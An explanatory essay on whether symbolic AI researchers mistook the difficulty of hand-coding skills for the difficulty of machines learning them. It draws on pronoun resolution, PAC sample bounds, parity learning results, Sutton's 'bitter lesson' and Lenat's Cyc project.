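# How hand-built AI shaped experts' predictions about what machines could learn

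## Two ways of building AI and the mistake in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, translating a letter or playing chess. There are two main ways of building it. In symbolic AI, people write explicit facts, rules and search procedures into a program. In a learned system, the program's behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts automatically using data. Symbolic AI led the field for about a quarter of a century, and many who worked in it expected machines to take a very long time to acquire language and everyday common sense. Learned systems have since acquired much of both. One explanation for the failed predictions is that these researchers mistook the difficulty of writing a skill down for the difficulty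 of getting a machine to acquire it.

### Deciding what "it" refers to

The small task of working out what a pronoun refers to illustrates both approaches. Readers do it without noticing, and a translation program has to do it too. Spanish, for instance, often drops pronouns that English needs, so a program translating into English has to supply them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a machine translation of a newspaper article that referred to a female professor as "he" because the software had lost track of who was speaking.

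A programmer writing rules by hand to work out what "it" refers to might start with agreement: "it" is singular, so the program looks for an earlier singular noun. This rule has exceptions, since English speakers call a company "it" in one sentence and "they" in the next. When several nouns agree, a second rule could choose the most recent. If a doctor finds an old map and Jim then finds an older one, "it" in the next sentence probably means Jim's map. But in "I ate the soup in my new bowl after cooking it for hours", the bowl is nearer, so the rule gives the wrong answer. To fix this, the programmer has to tell the program that soup is food and bowls are not, which requires a list of foods. In other sentences, such as "it is raining", the pronoun refers to nothing. The same is true of "you can make it in Hollywood", though not of "you can make it in advance". Jurafsky and Martin put such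 cases at between a quarter and a half of all uses of "it".

Good rules can still accomplish a lot. In *Deterministic Coreference Resolution Based on Entity-Centric, Precision-Ranked Rules*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2013) describe a program that works out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. It makes ten passes over the text, from the most reliable rule to the least. In their example, John, a musician, plays a new song while a girl listens to the song, and John then tells her, "It is my favorite." The first pass links "my" to John because he is the speaker. Later passes link the two mentions of John, and link "a new song" to "the song" because they share a main noun. The last pass matches each remaining pronoun to an earlier phrase by number, gender and whether the thing is alive, so it links "it" to the song rather than to John or the girl.

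*Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System* (2011) reports that the Stanford team's rules came first in both divisions of a 2011 contest for programs of this type, scoring 57.8 and 58.3 out of 100. They won the main division by 1.8 points, against a field that included learned systems. But when Lee and colleagues examined 115 of their program's errors, they attributed 41.7% to meaning and context. One text reported that regulators had seized a savings bank and later that a Mr. Keating was suing over the taking of "his property". A reader has to understand that both phrases describe the same seizure, and rules about number or gender don't help with that.

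The learned approach to the same task starts from examples. People mark which phrases in a large body of text refer to the same thing. One widely used collection, OntoNotes, holds about a million words of English marked this way. The simplest learned program takes a pronoun and an earlier phrase and outputs a probability that they refer to the same thing. In its training examples, a pronoun paired with its nearest true match counts as a "yes", and the same pronoun paired with any phrase in between counts as a "no". Training adjusts the program's parameters so that its probabilities fit these answers as closely as possible. Given a new text, the program works backwards from the pronoun and stops at the first phrase to which it gives a probability above one half.

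Nobody has to think of the soup and the bowl in advance. The early versions still took plenty of handwork, because researchers chose which clues the program could use, such as gender or distance, and someone had to mark up the million words. Lee and colleagues' reasons for going back to rules included the expense of hand-labelled data and the poor performance of learned systems on unfamiliar words and subjects.

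### Training a network on ordinary text

Most learned systems today are neural networks. A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and outputs a single number, which usually becomes input for other units. Nearly all of the network's parameters are weights. Before training, the weights and the network's output are more or less random.

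Training repeats one short cycle. The computer feeds an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates the loss, a number that is larger the worse the output was. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step changes very little, but over millions of steps the weights settle into values that give good answers, including on examples that were not in the training data.

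The computer needs right answers for this, and with pronouns people had to supply them. A language model avoids the problem because its task is to predict the next piece of text, and the text already contains the answer. Jurafsky and Martin use the phrase "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 of coming next, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If that word was "all", the loss is about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is about 2.53, and the weights need more correction.

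When a model learns to predict the next word, the text itself contains the correct answer. Course notes from Calvin University explain that no one has to annotate a document with that word, so developers can train on something close to the whole internet. Each position in a text is a new test, so a single article can supply thousands of examples, as the essay *How did large language models get that way* observes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is more than ten million times the amount of English text in OntoNotes.

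Around 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon ran an early version of next-word prediction with people. He had them guess a hidden text letter by letter, correcting them when they were wrong, to measure how much information English carries. A good guess often depends on more than grammar. Knowing that roses, dahlias, and peonies are all flowers helps to complete "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and completing "The square root of 4 is" takes arithmetic. A model can pick up prejudices in the same way, for example that professors are men. It can also learn the pronoun task. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers who examined the insides of trained language models found components that connect a mention of a person or thing with an earlier mention of it, even though the models had been trained only to predict.

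After this stage, developers usually train a language model further on sample instructions with good responses, people's choices between two answers, and problems in subjects like mathematics where a computer can check the result.

### From symbolic AI to language models

Learning from data is as old an idea in AI as writing rules. In the 1950s, while Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were building programs that proved theorems by manipulating symbols, laboratories at Cornell and Stanford were experimenting with small neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin date the dominance of the symbolic approach from roughly 1965 to the early 1990s and attribute much of it to two attacks on the alternatives. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from 1957 against statistical models of language, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of neural networks in 1969. In the 1980s companies sold "expert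 systems" that encoded specialists' rules, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense.

The return to statistical methods began with speech recognition. Between 1975 and 1985, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM recognised spoken words using statistics about which words tend to follow which, and coined the term "language model" for the part of the system that used these statistics. By about 1990, researchers working on written text had adopted the same methods. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, spread quickly after one such network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Large language models followed from 2018, and in 2019 researchers at OpenAI showed that a person could type a question and have the model continue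 the text with an answer. Until then, each new task had generally needed its own labelled examples.

By August 2026, Jurafsky and Martin had written that language models had "completely revolutionized" programming and that machine translations were sometimes as good as a professional translator's or better. One weakness they list is that models tend to guess what a user means when they should ask. Symbolic programs still have some advantages. Scientific American describes them as good at logic and clear in how they work, but poor at handling anything as messy as human language, because the collections of rules they need are hard to build and slow to search.

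### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The best-known lesson from this history comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps for a while, but progress then levels off. Eventually a rival method that relies on search or learning, and on far more computation, overtakes it. He argues that this happened because computing kept getting cheaper while researchers worked as though the supply were fixed.

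The essay's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program built on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go followed some twenty years later. The 2011 pronoun contest fits the pattern reasonably well. Carefully written rules won that year, but Jurafsky and Martin describe modern systems for the task as neural networks.

Sutton's claim is about which research methods win, not how well experts judge the difficulty of a task. The chess researchers in his essay were dismayed that a method they disliked had succeeded first, but they had not thought championship chess was beyond machines. Researchers can be right or wrong about the date of success whichever method they back. Sutton's division of the field also differs from the one between symbolic and learned systems. He puts the 1997 chess program on the winning side, although people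 wrote its search procedure by hand and learning played little part in it. The dispute that followed was also about methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that chips were no longer improving at the old rate, and that the computers in a self-driving car draw about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

### The charge and what would test it

In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a set of interview questions drafted with the help of language models, Gwern (2026) judges the people involved more harshly. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec was forecasting machine intelligence from the growth of computing power. Gwern writes that to believe him then, a reader had to believe that the leaders of symbolic AI, the cognitive scientists and the philosophers of mind were "collectively completely and totally wrong".

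The charge is that researchers who built AI by hand predicted wrongly because they judged how long machines would lack a skill by how hard the skill was to write down. Someone who had spent years on pronouns, adding lists of foods and patterns for "it is likely that", could easily conclude that the job was endless. But that experience is evidence about hand-coding difficulty, the labour of writing the program. A learned system needs examples, computation and feedback, which the labour of writing rules does not directly measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2022) describes a related error, the assumption that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", in which people judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes a human. She lists how to assess a domain's difficulty for AI as an open question.

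This version of the charge can be tested. Testing it requires dated predictions in which an identifiable person said beforehand that a particular skill was impossible or far off. The predictions must also have been made for the right reasons. The charge would fit a researcher who wrote in 1985 that machines would not follow stories for a century because nobody could enter all the necessary facts. If the stated reason was that computers were too slow, or that a machine without a body could not understand the world, the forecast may have failed just as badly, but because of a different mistake. People who built AI by hand should also have done worse than others who were forecasting the same skills at the same time. Gwern's list of people who were mistaken poses a problem for the charge here, because it includes philosophers of mind, most of whom never wrote rules into a program. If they were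 just as wrong, rule-writing can hardly be the whole explanation.

The claim would be more directly weakened if many predictions by symbolic researchers had held up, or if these researchers had habitually promised too much too soon, because anyone guided by the labour of writing rules should have been cautious. There may also be a selection effect. People retell failed predictions of impossibility and forget the ones that came true, so a collection of famous errors could look damning even if the group's overall record was ordinary.

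A fair judgment of a prediction also depends on the evidence available at the time. A researcher who doubted in 2011 that machines would learn to work out what "it" refers to could point to that year's contest, in which hand-written rules had beaten the learned systems. That doubt might have proved wrong within a few years even if the researcher had not confused what people can write by hand with what machines can learn.

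## Hard to write by hand and hard to learn

Hand-coding difficulty is the expert labour needed to write a program that does a task to a stated standard. Learning difficulty is the examples, computation and feedback on its answers that a given learning method needs to reach the same standard. Both depend on the standard chosen. Reading handwritten digits with one error in twenty is much easier than reading them with one error in four hundred, whether the program is hand-coded or learned. Difficulty also depends on the resources available. Three programmers with a year may find a task hopeless that a large laboratory finds routine, and a training run that takes a month in one decade may take an hour in the next.

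### Learning as the absence of programming

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made the distinction precise while companies were selling expert systems. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) counted a program as learned if a machine had acquired it "by any means other than explicit programming". He was thinking of skills such as recognising a table. He wrote that people who wanted to pass such skills to machines were frustrated because they could not say what procedure they themselves followed.

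In Valiant's set-up, the learner receives examples of a concept, can sometimes also check whether a case it chooses fits, and must then produce a program that recognises the concept. Valiant allowed this program to be wrong on a small share of cases, and the whole procedure to fail occasionally because the examples happened to be unrepresentative. But he required the number of steps to stay manageable as the problem grew, so it could not, for instance, double with every added feature.

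In Valiant's account of learning, errors count only in proportion to how often the cases they affect occur. He imagined a world in which one robot has worked out how to recognise an elephant. If its rule has a suitable logical form, it can teach other robots just by calling out "elephant" whenever one appears. The robots' programs may harmlessly disagree about creatures that never appear. A programmer writing rules in advance has to guess which cases will matter, whereas a learner's examples already reflect which cases are common.

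Valiant expected some programming to remain necessary even when machines could learn. He represented knowledge as logical formulas partly because the best-known expert systems used little else, and his results suggested that machines could learn only fairly simple formulas directly. He expected that for skills beyond some level of difficulty, a teacher would have to name the intermediate concepts and put them in order, much as a programmer does.

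### How many examples are enough

Later work in this tradition produced a simple formula. Suppose a learner has a fixed list of candidate rules and picks any rule that gets every training example right. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, show that the learner has enough examples if

*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

Here *m* is the number of examples, *H* is the list of candidate rules and |*H*| is the number of rules in it. ε (epsilon) is the highest error rate on new cases that the user will accept, and δ (delta) is the highest acceptable chance that the examples were misleading and the chosen rule's error rate is above ε. ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly, so multiplying the number of rules by a thousand adds only about 6.9 to ln |*H*|.

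The proof takes a few lines in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). A rule counts as bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets *m* independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that at least one of them gets all *m* examples right is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for *m* gives the formula.

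For example, a rule might join conditions with "and", as in "it has feathers and it lays eggs and it does not have fur". For each of 20 yes/no features, such a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the feature. That makes three options per feature, as Vempala (2023) explains in *PAC Learning*, and 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. The natural logarithm of 3^20 is 21.97. With an error rate of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, 1/ε is 20 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.00. The formula gives 20 × (21.97 + 3.00), so 500 examples are enough to choose among the 3.5 billion rules. Doubling the number of features to 40 squares the number of rules but raises the number of examples only to 939.

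According to the formula, any rule that fits the examples will do, but the formula doesn't show how to find one or how much computing time that takes. Valiant described a quick method for and-rules: start with every possible condition, and strike out each one that a positive example violates. Most other kinds of rule have no such quick method. Trying every computer program of just ten characters would mean checking about 10^21 of them (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*).

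The formula also assumes that the right rule is on the list. Robert Schapire showed a class at Princeton what can happen when it isn't. He flipped coins to produce a yes/no label for each number from 1 to 30, so there was no rule to find, and asked the students to guess the labels. The student who did best on the first ten numbers got 20% of them wrong, and then got 40% of the next ten wrong. The formula assumes, too, that new cases come from the same source as the examples. The Stanford team was describing a failure of this assumption when it complained that learned systems did poorly on unfamiliar subjects.

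The number of examples in the formula grows in proportion to ln|*H*|, which, as Schapire and Cofer note, in effect measures how long the descriptions of the rules are. This gives the symbolic researchers some support, since a learner that has to consider longer programs needs more examples, but a very long set of rules does not by itself put that number out of reach. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the set of all rules that a program of up to a billion bits can carry out. For a 5% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 14 billion examples, far fewer than Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens. The comparison is loose, since the words of a text are not independent examples with one right answer each. The formula also gives a sufficient number of examples, so a learner may manage with far fewer.

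### Four combinations

A task can be hard to write rules for but easy for a machine to learn, easy to write rules for but hard to learn, hard in both ways, or easy in both. The labour of writing rules is therefore not a reliable guide to how long machines would take to learn a skill. In the table, "learn" means learn by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step adjustment of a neural network's weights.

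| | Easy to learn | Hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to write** | An and-rule over 20 features | The parity of a hidden subset of bits |
| **Hard to write** | Reading handwritten digits | Reading a strong cipher without its key |

A programmer can write an and-rule in one line. Such a rule is also simple to learn, because it can always be represented by comparing a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and methods for learning weighted sums are among the oldest in the field.

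Handwritten digits, by contrast, are hard to recognise with a hand-built program. People write a 4 open or closed and a 7 with or without a bar, and any digit may be slanted, cramped or broken. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) wrote that researchers had known since the early days of the field that such variety made it "almost impossible" to build an accurate recogniser entirely by hand. They advocated learning and compared only trained systems, so their claim is practitioners' testimony rather than a measurement. It is credible because existing systems already combined handwork with learning, and most of the design effort went into the handmade part.

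LeCun and colleagues compared programs on labelled digits handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, using 60,000 for training and another 10,000 for testing. A simple weighted sum of the pixels got 12% of the test digits wrong. A program that matched each test digit to the most similar training image got 5.0% wrong and required "no thought on the part of the designer". A neural network called LeNet-5 got 0.95% wrong, and a combination of three related networks got 0.7% wrong. Fourteen years later, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) reported an error rate of 0.23% in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, compared with an estimated 0.2% for people.

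How easy the digits were to learn therefore depended on the accuracy required. Reaching a 5% error rate required no design, while near-human accuracy required 35 networks, each trained for almost 14 hours on graphics chips.

Decoding a cipher without its key is hard to program by hand and hard to learn. Anyone who has the key can write a decoding program, but without it nobody knows what to write. Valiant argued that learning from examples does not help either. If an attacker cannot efficiently break a cipher even after seeing the coded form of any messages the attacker chooses, then no efficient procedure can learn the cipher from such examples, because that procedure would also break it. The argument depends on the conjecture that such ciphers exist. Claiming that an everyday skill is hard in both ways would be riskier, because that amounts to a forecast about learning methods that nobody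 has tried yet.

### Parity, and how much depends on the learner

The parity task starts from a string of 0s and 1s in which only some of the positions count. The answer is whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even. A programmer who knows which positions count can write this in one line of code.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, picked the positions at random and used labelled strings to train a neural network large enough to represent any rule of this type. Training became harder as the strings grew, and at about 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable time. A shortage of information did not cause this failure. There are 2^30 parity rules on 30 bits, about a billion, and with the same 5% settings the sample formula gives just 476 examples, slightly fewer than for the and-rules over 20 features.

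Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess with nine of ten positions correct scores no better than a coin flip. Gradient descent needs some sign that a small change has helped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that with *d* bits, the part of the gradient that depends on which rule is correct has a variance of at most *G*²/2^*d*, where *G* measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. At 30 bits, the divisor is about a billion. Training therefore moves the weights in almost the same direction whichever rule is correct, and a larger network does not change this.

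Flat stretches in training are a bigger obstacle to learning parity than dead ends. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, a 2026 paper, examines a type of model in which training on parity cannot get permanently stuck at a wrong answer. A path that reduces the error always exists, but from some half-learned states it is extremely flat at the start, and it gets flatter as the number of bits increases.

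A different learner finds the rule almost at once. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the first, second or third position counts, and 0 otherwise. If the string 110 has the answer "odd", *a* + *b* is odd. If 011 has the answer "even", *b* + *c* is even. If 001 has the answer "odd", *c* is 1, so *b* is 1 and *a* is 0. The second and third positions therefore count. Each example gives one equation, and the school method of eliminating unknowns one by one solves them. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that the number of examples this takes grows only in proportion to the number of bits. The method needs correct labels, because one wrong answer can spoil the equations derived from it.

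Shoshani and Shamir's main result concerns parity rules fixed in advance, including the one in which every position counts, so that nothing is hidden. They proved that, for a simple network with standard random starting weights and a little noise in each step, gradient descent still needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of positions that count. This answers much of the objection that the comparison is unfair because the programmer knows which positions count and the network has to discover them.

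Even this result applies to only one kind of learner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a network designed to read the string bit by bit can learn the rule in which all positions count. Other researchers have built networks with specially chosen starting weights that make gradient descent carry out the elimination method. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the right algorithm can also recover the rule from the gradients on a list of random strings, although ordinary training does not. Shoshani and Shamir give the extreme case of a "learner" that always returns one particular rule and so has learned that rule without any examples. Whether a task is hard to learn therefore depends on the learning method.

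In a recent demonstration, Singhal and colleagues used strings of 100 bits in which ten positions determined the label, allowing about 17 trillion possible rules. After training on 100,000 examples, a small language model labelled all of them correctly but got only 50.7% of new strings right. They then gave a much stronger model, GPT-5-Thinking, 100 examples and asked it for up to five short programs that might explain them. A separate program ran the candidates on another 100 examples and kept the best one, which labelled every new string correctly. When GPT-5-Thinking could not use software tools, the same procedure scored 50.4%.

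The successful learner in this experiment produced the short, explicit rule that a symbolic programmer would have written, without anyone having to write it. But the method scored only 50.1% on a task whose labels came from SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, even though a programmer can call that function in one line of code.

### What learning difficulty depends on

Digits became easy for machines to learn because people had produced examples that could be collected. The number of rules needed to describe the skill had little to do with it. LeCun and colleagues attributed the progress in their field partly to large databases, which existed for problems "with a large market and wide interest". Post offices and banks wanted machines to read handwriting, so there were plenty of labelled digits. Language provides far more examples, in the form of ordinary text. A skill that people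 use silently or rarely may leave almost no examples, even if its rules would fit on a page.

A learner also needs a training signal, meaning information about how good its output was. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested how much this matters using small images, each containing one sloping line. The network saw a group of images and had to report whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. With only the final answer as feedback, it learned slowly, and it made no progress on larger groups. When it also received the correct slope of each line, it learned the same rule much faster, in 2,500 training steps instead of 20,000. For some tasks a computer can easily check results and supply the signal itself, but for others people have to judge every answer.

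Faster computers made it easier for machines to learn to recognize handwritten digits. The task had not changed, and nobody could have predicted the increase in speed by studying it. Cireşan and colleagues trained deep networks with a standard method that had previously struggled on such networks. They explained that ordinary computers had become more than 60,000 times faster since the early 1990s, and that graphics chips added a further factor of 50 to 100.

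Finally, the model has to suit the task. LeCun and colleagues trained a plain network with well over 200,000 weights that got 4.7% of the digits wrong, while an early version of LeNet with only about 2,600 adjustable parameters got 1.7% wrong. LeNet's designers had built in the assumption that a useful pattern, such as the end of a stroke, can appear anywhere in an image. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compare such assumptions to the instincts of rats, which readily learn to avoid a food that made them sick but do not learn to avoid one that came with an electric shock. They point out that no learner can succeed without some built-in assumptions.

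A rule-writer's experience has some bearing only on this last condition. Somebody who has spent years on handwriting knows which differences between shapes matter, and that knowledge of the task's structure can help in designing a model. But a rule-writer cannot tell from a long list of exceptions whether a simple assumption and enough data would handle most of them.

### Difficulty for people and proofs of hardness

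How hard a task is for people is a separate question from how hard it is to program or to learn from examples. People recognise speech and drive cars without being able to explain how, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give this as a reason such tasks are hard to program. Hardly anyone could work out on paper whether a 100-digit number is prime, yet a programmer can use a short standard test. The networks that Singhal and colleagues trained on examples of this task did only a little better than chance. Moravec's paradox is the generalisation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa, though the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes it.

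Computer scientists can also prove that certain learning problems are hard, but such proofs are easy to misread. In 1998 Michael Kearns showed that a broad family of methods, which learn only from averages over many examples, must take an exponential number of steps on some parity rule. Gradient descent is close to being such a method. But as Shoshani and Shamir explain, the theorem establishes only that at least one rule in the class is hard for each method, without identifying which one. A practical skill such as reading digits involves one particular rule, or a few, so a proof about the worst member of a large class may not apply to it. Such a proof also doesn't imply that the rule is hard to write by hand, since parity takes one line.

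Theory gave little positive guidance about digits either. LeCun and colleagues measured how learnable digits were by training networks and counting the mistakes. They called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many adjustable parameters did so well on new images, and offered only a conjecture about why. In 1998, even researchers who had spent years building learned systems could measure how hard a task was to learn far better than they could explain it.

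## Lenat's argument that knowledge must be written in before machines can learn

A long list of exceptions does not show that a machine cannot learn a task. Anyone who expected language or common sense to stay out of reach for decades needed a further reason, and in symbolic AI that reason was often knowledge. The argument has four steps:

1. The task requires a large body of knowledge about the world.
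2. People cannot write that knowledge down in a reasonable time.
3. A machine cannot get the knowledge in any other way.
4. So the task is far off.

The second premise describes what researchers call the knowledge bottleneck, the slow and costly work of putting human knowledge into a program by hand. By itself, this difficulty shows only that writing the program by hand would take too long. The argument needs the third premise to reach a forecast about machines.

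Researchers took the first premise to an extreme when they called a task AI-complete, meaning that a machine could do it only after somebody had solved all of AI. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, apply the term to parts of language understanding such as choosing the right sense of a word or recognising sarcasm, on the idea that almost any fact about the world may matter for some sentence. But calling a task AI-complete does not predict when machines will be able to do it. If one method supplied broad knowledge, many AI-complete tasks could become feasible at about the same time.

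Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984, accepted the first and third premises but rejected the second. He believed that a team could write down enough common sense in about a decade, and that people had to do this because machines would not learn it by themselves. He was therefore optimistic about AI despite being pessimistic about machine learning. His work is the clearest test of the third premise because he stated it openly, gave his reasons and spent the rest of his career acting on it.

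### McCarthy's advice taker and Bar-Hillel's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had earlier proposed a milder version of the third premise. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) described a program called the advice taker, which would deduce what to do from facts that a user gave it in a logical language. His ultimate aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do, but he thought a program could learn something only if it was first "capable of being told it".

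His reason concerned how a machine represents what it knows. A machine could try random changes to a neural network or a program, but very few would produce interesting behaviour. A small change in an abstract idea might also require many scattered changes in the network or program. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already improving its play by adjusting the weights it gave to features of a position, but McCarthy pointed out that neither it nor any other scheme then proposed could discover an abstract principle of checkers strategy.

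McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program has sixteen premises, including that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, that one can walk around at home and drive within the county, and that if *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*. The program is supposed to deduce from these that the man should walk to his car and drive to the airport. McCarthy assumed that a machine with human competence would already have nearly all of these premises in its memory.

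The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a prominent sceptic about machine translation, replied that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked how a machine with "countless millions of facts" in memory would pick out the few it needed. He also doubted that the conclusion followed, because a taxi might be cheaper and the right choice depends on the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car. He thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

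McCarthy answered that the memory would contain general rules instead of a sentence for every possible journey. A county with *n* known places has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of places, so 1,000 places would require 499,500 sentences, which nobody memorizes. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but thought that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make the rest easy.

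McCarthy's maxim is weaker than the third premise. It requires knowledge to be in a form that someone could state, but doesn't require anyone to state it. Users can now tell language models things in plain English, but the models acquired this ability through training, which reverses even the order McCarthy expected.

### Why Lenat expected learning to fail

Before Cyc, Lenat had built two programs that were supposed to make discoveries. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It produced hundreds of surprising results, then stopped finding more. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields before it, too, stopped making discoveries.

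Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, had expected computer time to limit these programs. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) concluded that the programs had instead been limited by how little they knew at the start, because a learner that knows little learns slowly. They compared the programs to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) had made the same point in *CYC*, the first published plan for Cyc. They wrote that people usually understand a new thing by comparing it with something familiar and noting the differences, which is why a child might ask whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car.

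Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a graph with three curves, showing how fast a program can gain knowledge from people typing it in, from reading, and from making discoveries. The typing rate stays roughly constant however much the program already knows. The other two start near zero and climb as its knowledge grows. They concluded that the quickest way to build up its knowledge is for people to type until the curves cross and then let the machine read. One of their premises was "Learning will not be an effective means to get to that stage", so people would have to build the starting stock of knowledge piece by piece.

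To the objection that babies seem to start from nothing, they replied that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain and senses, so that the brain receives edges, shapes and motion instead of raw data. They also rejected the hope that a larger neural network would be enough, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers who wanted the world to be simpler than it is. They argued that more hardware speeds up a search by a fixed factor, while the search often grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

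Lenat was therefore pessimistic about learning because he had watched learning programs stall, not because of the labour of writing rules, which he considered manageable. The charge that symbolic researchers confused "hard to write" with "hard to learn" fits him poorly. His error was to generalise from one kind of learner to all of them. AM and Eurisko searched for new concepts by applying rules that Lenat had written, rather than by adjusting millions of numbers to fit a huge stock of examples. The parity experiments showed that a task one learning method fails at can be simple for another.

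### The argument of the 1995 paper

Eleven years into the project, Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* why the team had not relied on machine learning or language understanding from the start. He called both "free-lunch tactics" and gave examples of language that takes prior knowledge to interpret. If the police arrested the demonstrators because "they" feared violence, "they" means the police, but if "they" advocated violence, it means the demonstrators. The word "pen" means an enclosure when a box is in it and a writing tool when it is in a box. A translator into Japanese, which has different words for hot and cold water, has to know that the water Mary pours into a kettle is cold and that the water she pours out after the kettle whistles is hot.

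Lenat then claimed that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions", whereas a program that already knew a few things about kettles or the police could answer them easily. He also claimed that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". Together these claims imply a vicious circle, because a machine needs common sense to read but would have to read to get common sense. He concluded that the only way out was for people to write roughly a million axioms by hand. He expected that from the mid-1990s the machine would have enough of them to gather further knowledge by reading and learning.

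The first claim was reasonable for the statistics of the time. Lenat gave the example of a sentence about Huck resting his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock", where "sock" is a typing error for "dock". A program that counts pairs of words will favour "sock", because the words "sock" and "toes" often appear together. But socks are not wooden, and people do not usually rest their toes on them. A method that weighs all the words together can use that evidence, so the failure of simple counts did not show that every statistical method would fail.

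Lenat was cautious about this conclusion. He wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun Cyc in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success". He asked whether Cyc was necessary, answered "Nobody knows", and expected experience to settle the matter. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum had ranked their claims by confidence. They said they had overwhelming evidence that difficult tasks require specific knowledge, but only a "moderate basis" for the plan of entering knowledge by hand before having machines learn.

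### Writing down common sense

Most of what Cyc needed was knowledge that writers leave out. In their 1985 plan, Lenat and colleagues illustrated this with two sentences: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To draw the same conclusions, a program needs the information that a person has to be alive to react to an event, that news of famous people spreads, and that it is especially likely to reach their rivals. The team also had to write down a hierarchy of human motives to explain why anyone would pass the news on.

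The staff found such knowledge by looking for places where a writer had relied on the reader to know something already. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A staff member would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise that animals have heads, that an animal normally has only one, and that two animals do not share one. Each statement was true only by default, since there are exceptions such as two-headed calves.

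Cyc drew conclusions from these statements by a procedure resembling mathematical proof. Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to work out whether the person is smiling. It has statements that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is an important achievement, that an achievement by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and the steps serve as its explanation.

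Lenat thought the job was feasible because one general rule can replace a huge number of specific ones. It would take on the order of a hundred million rules to state separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Cyc's staff instead gave the system the standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

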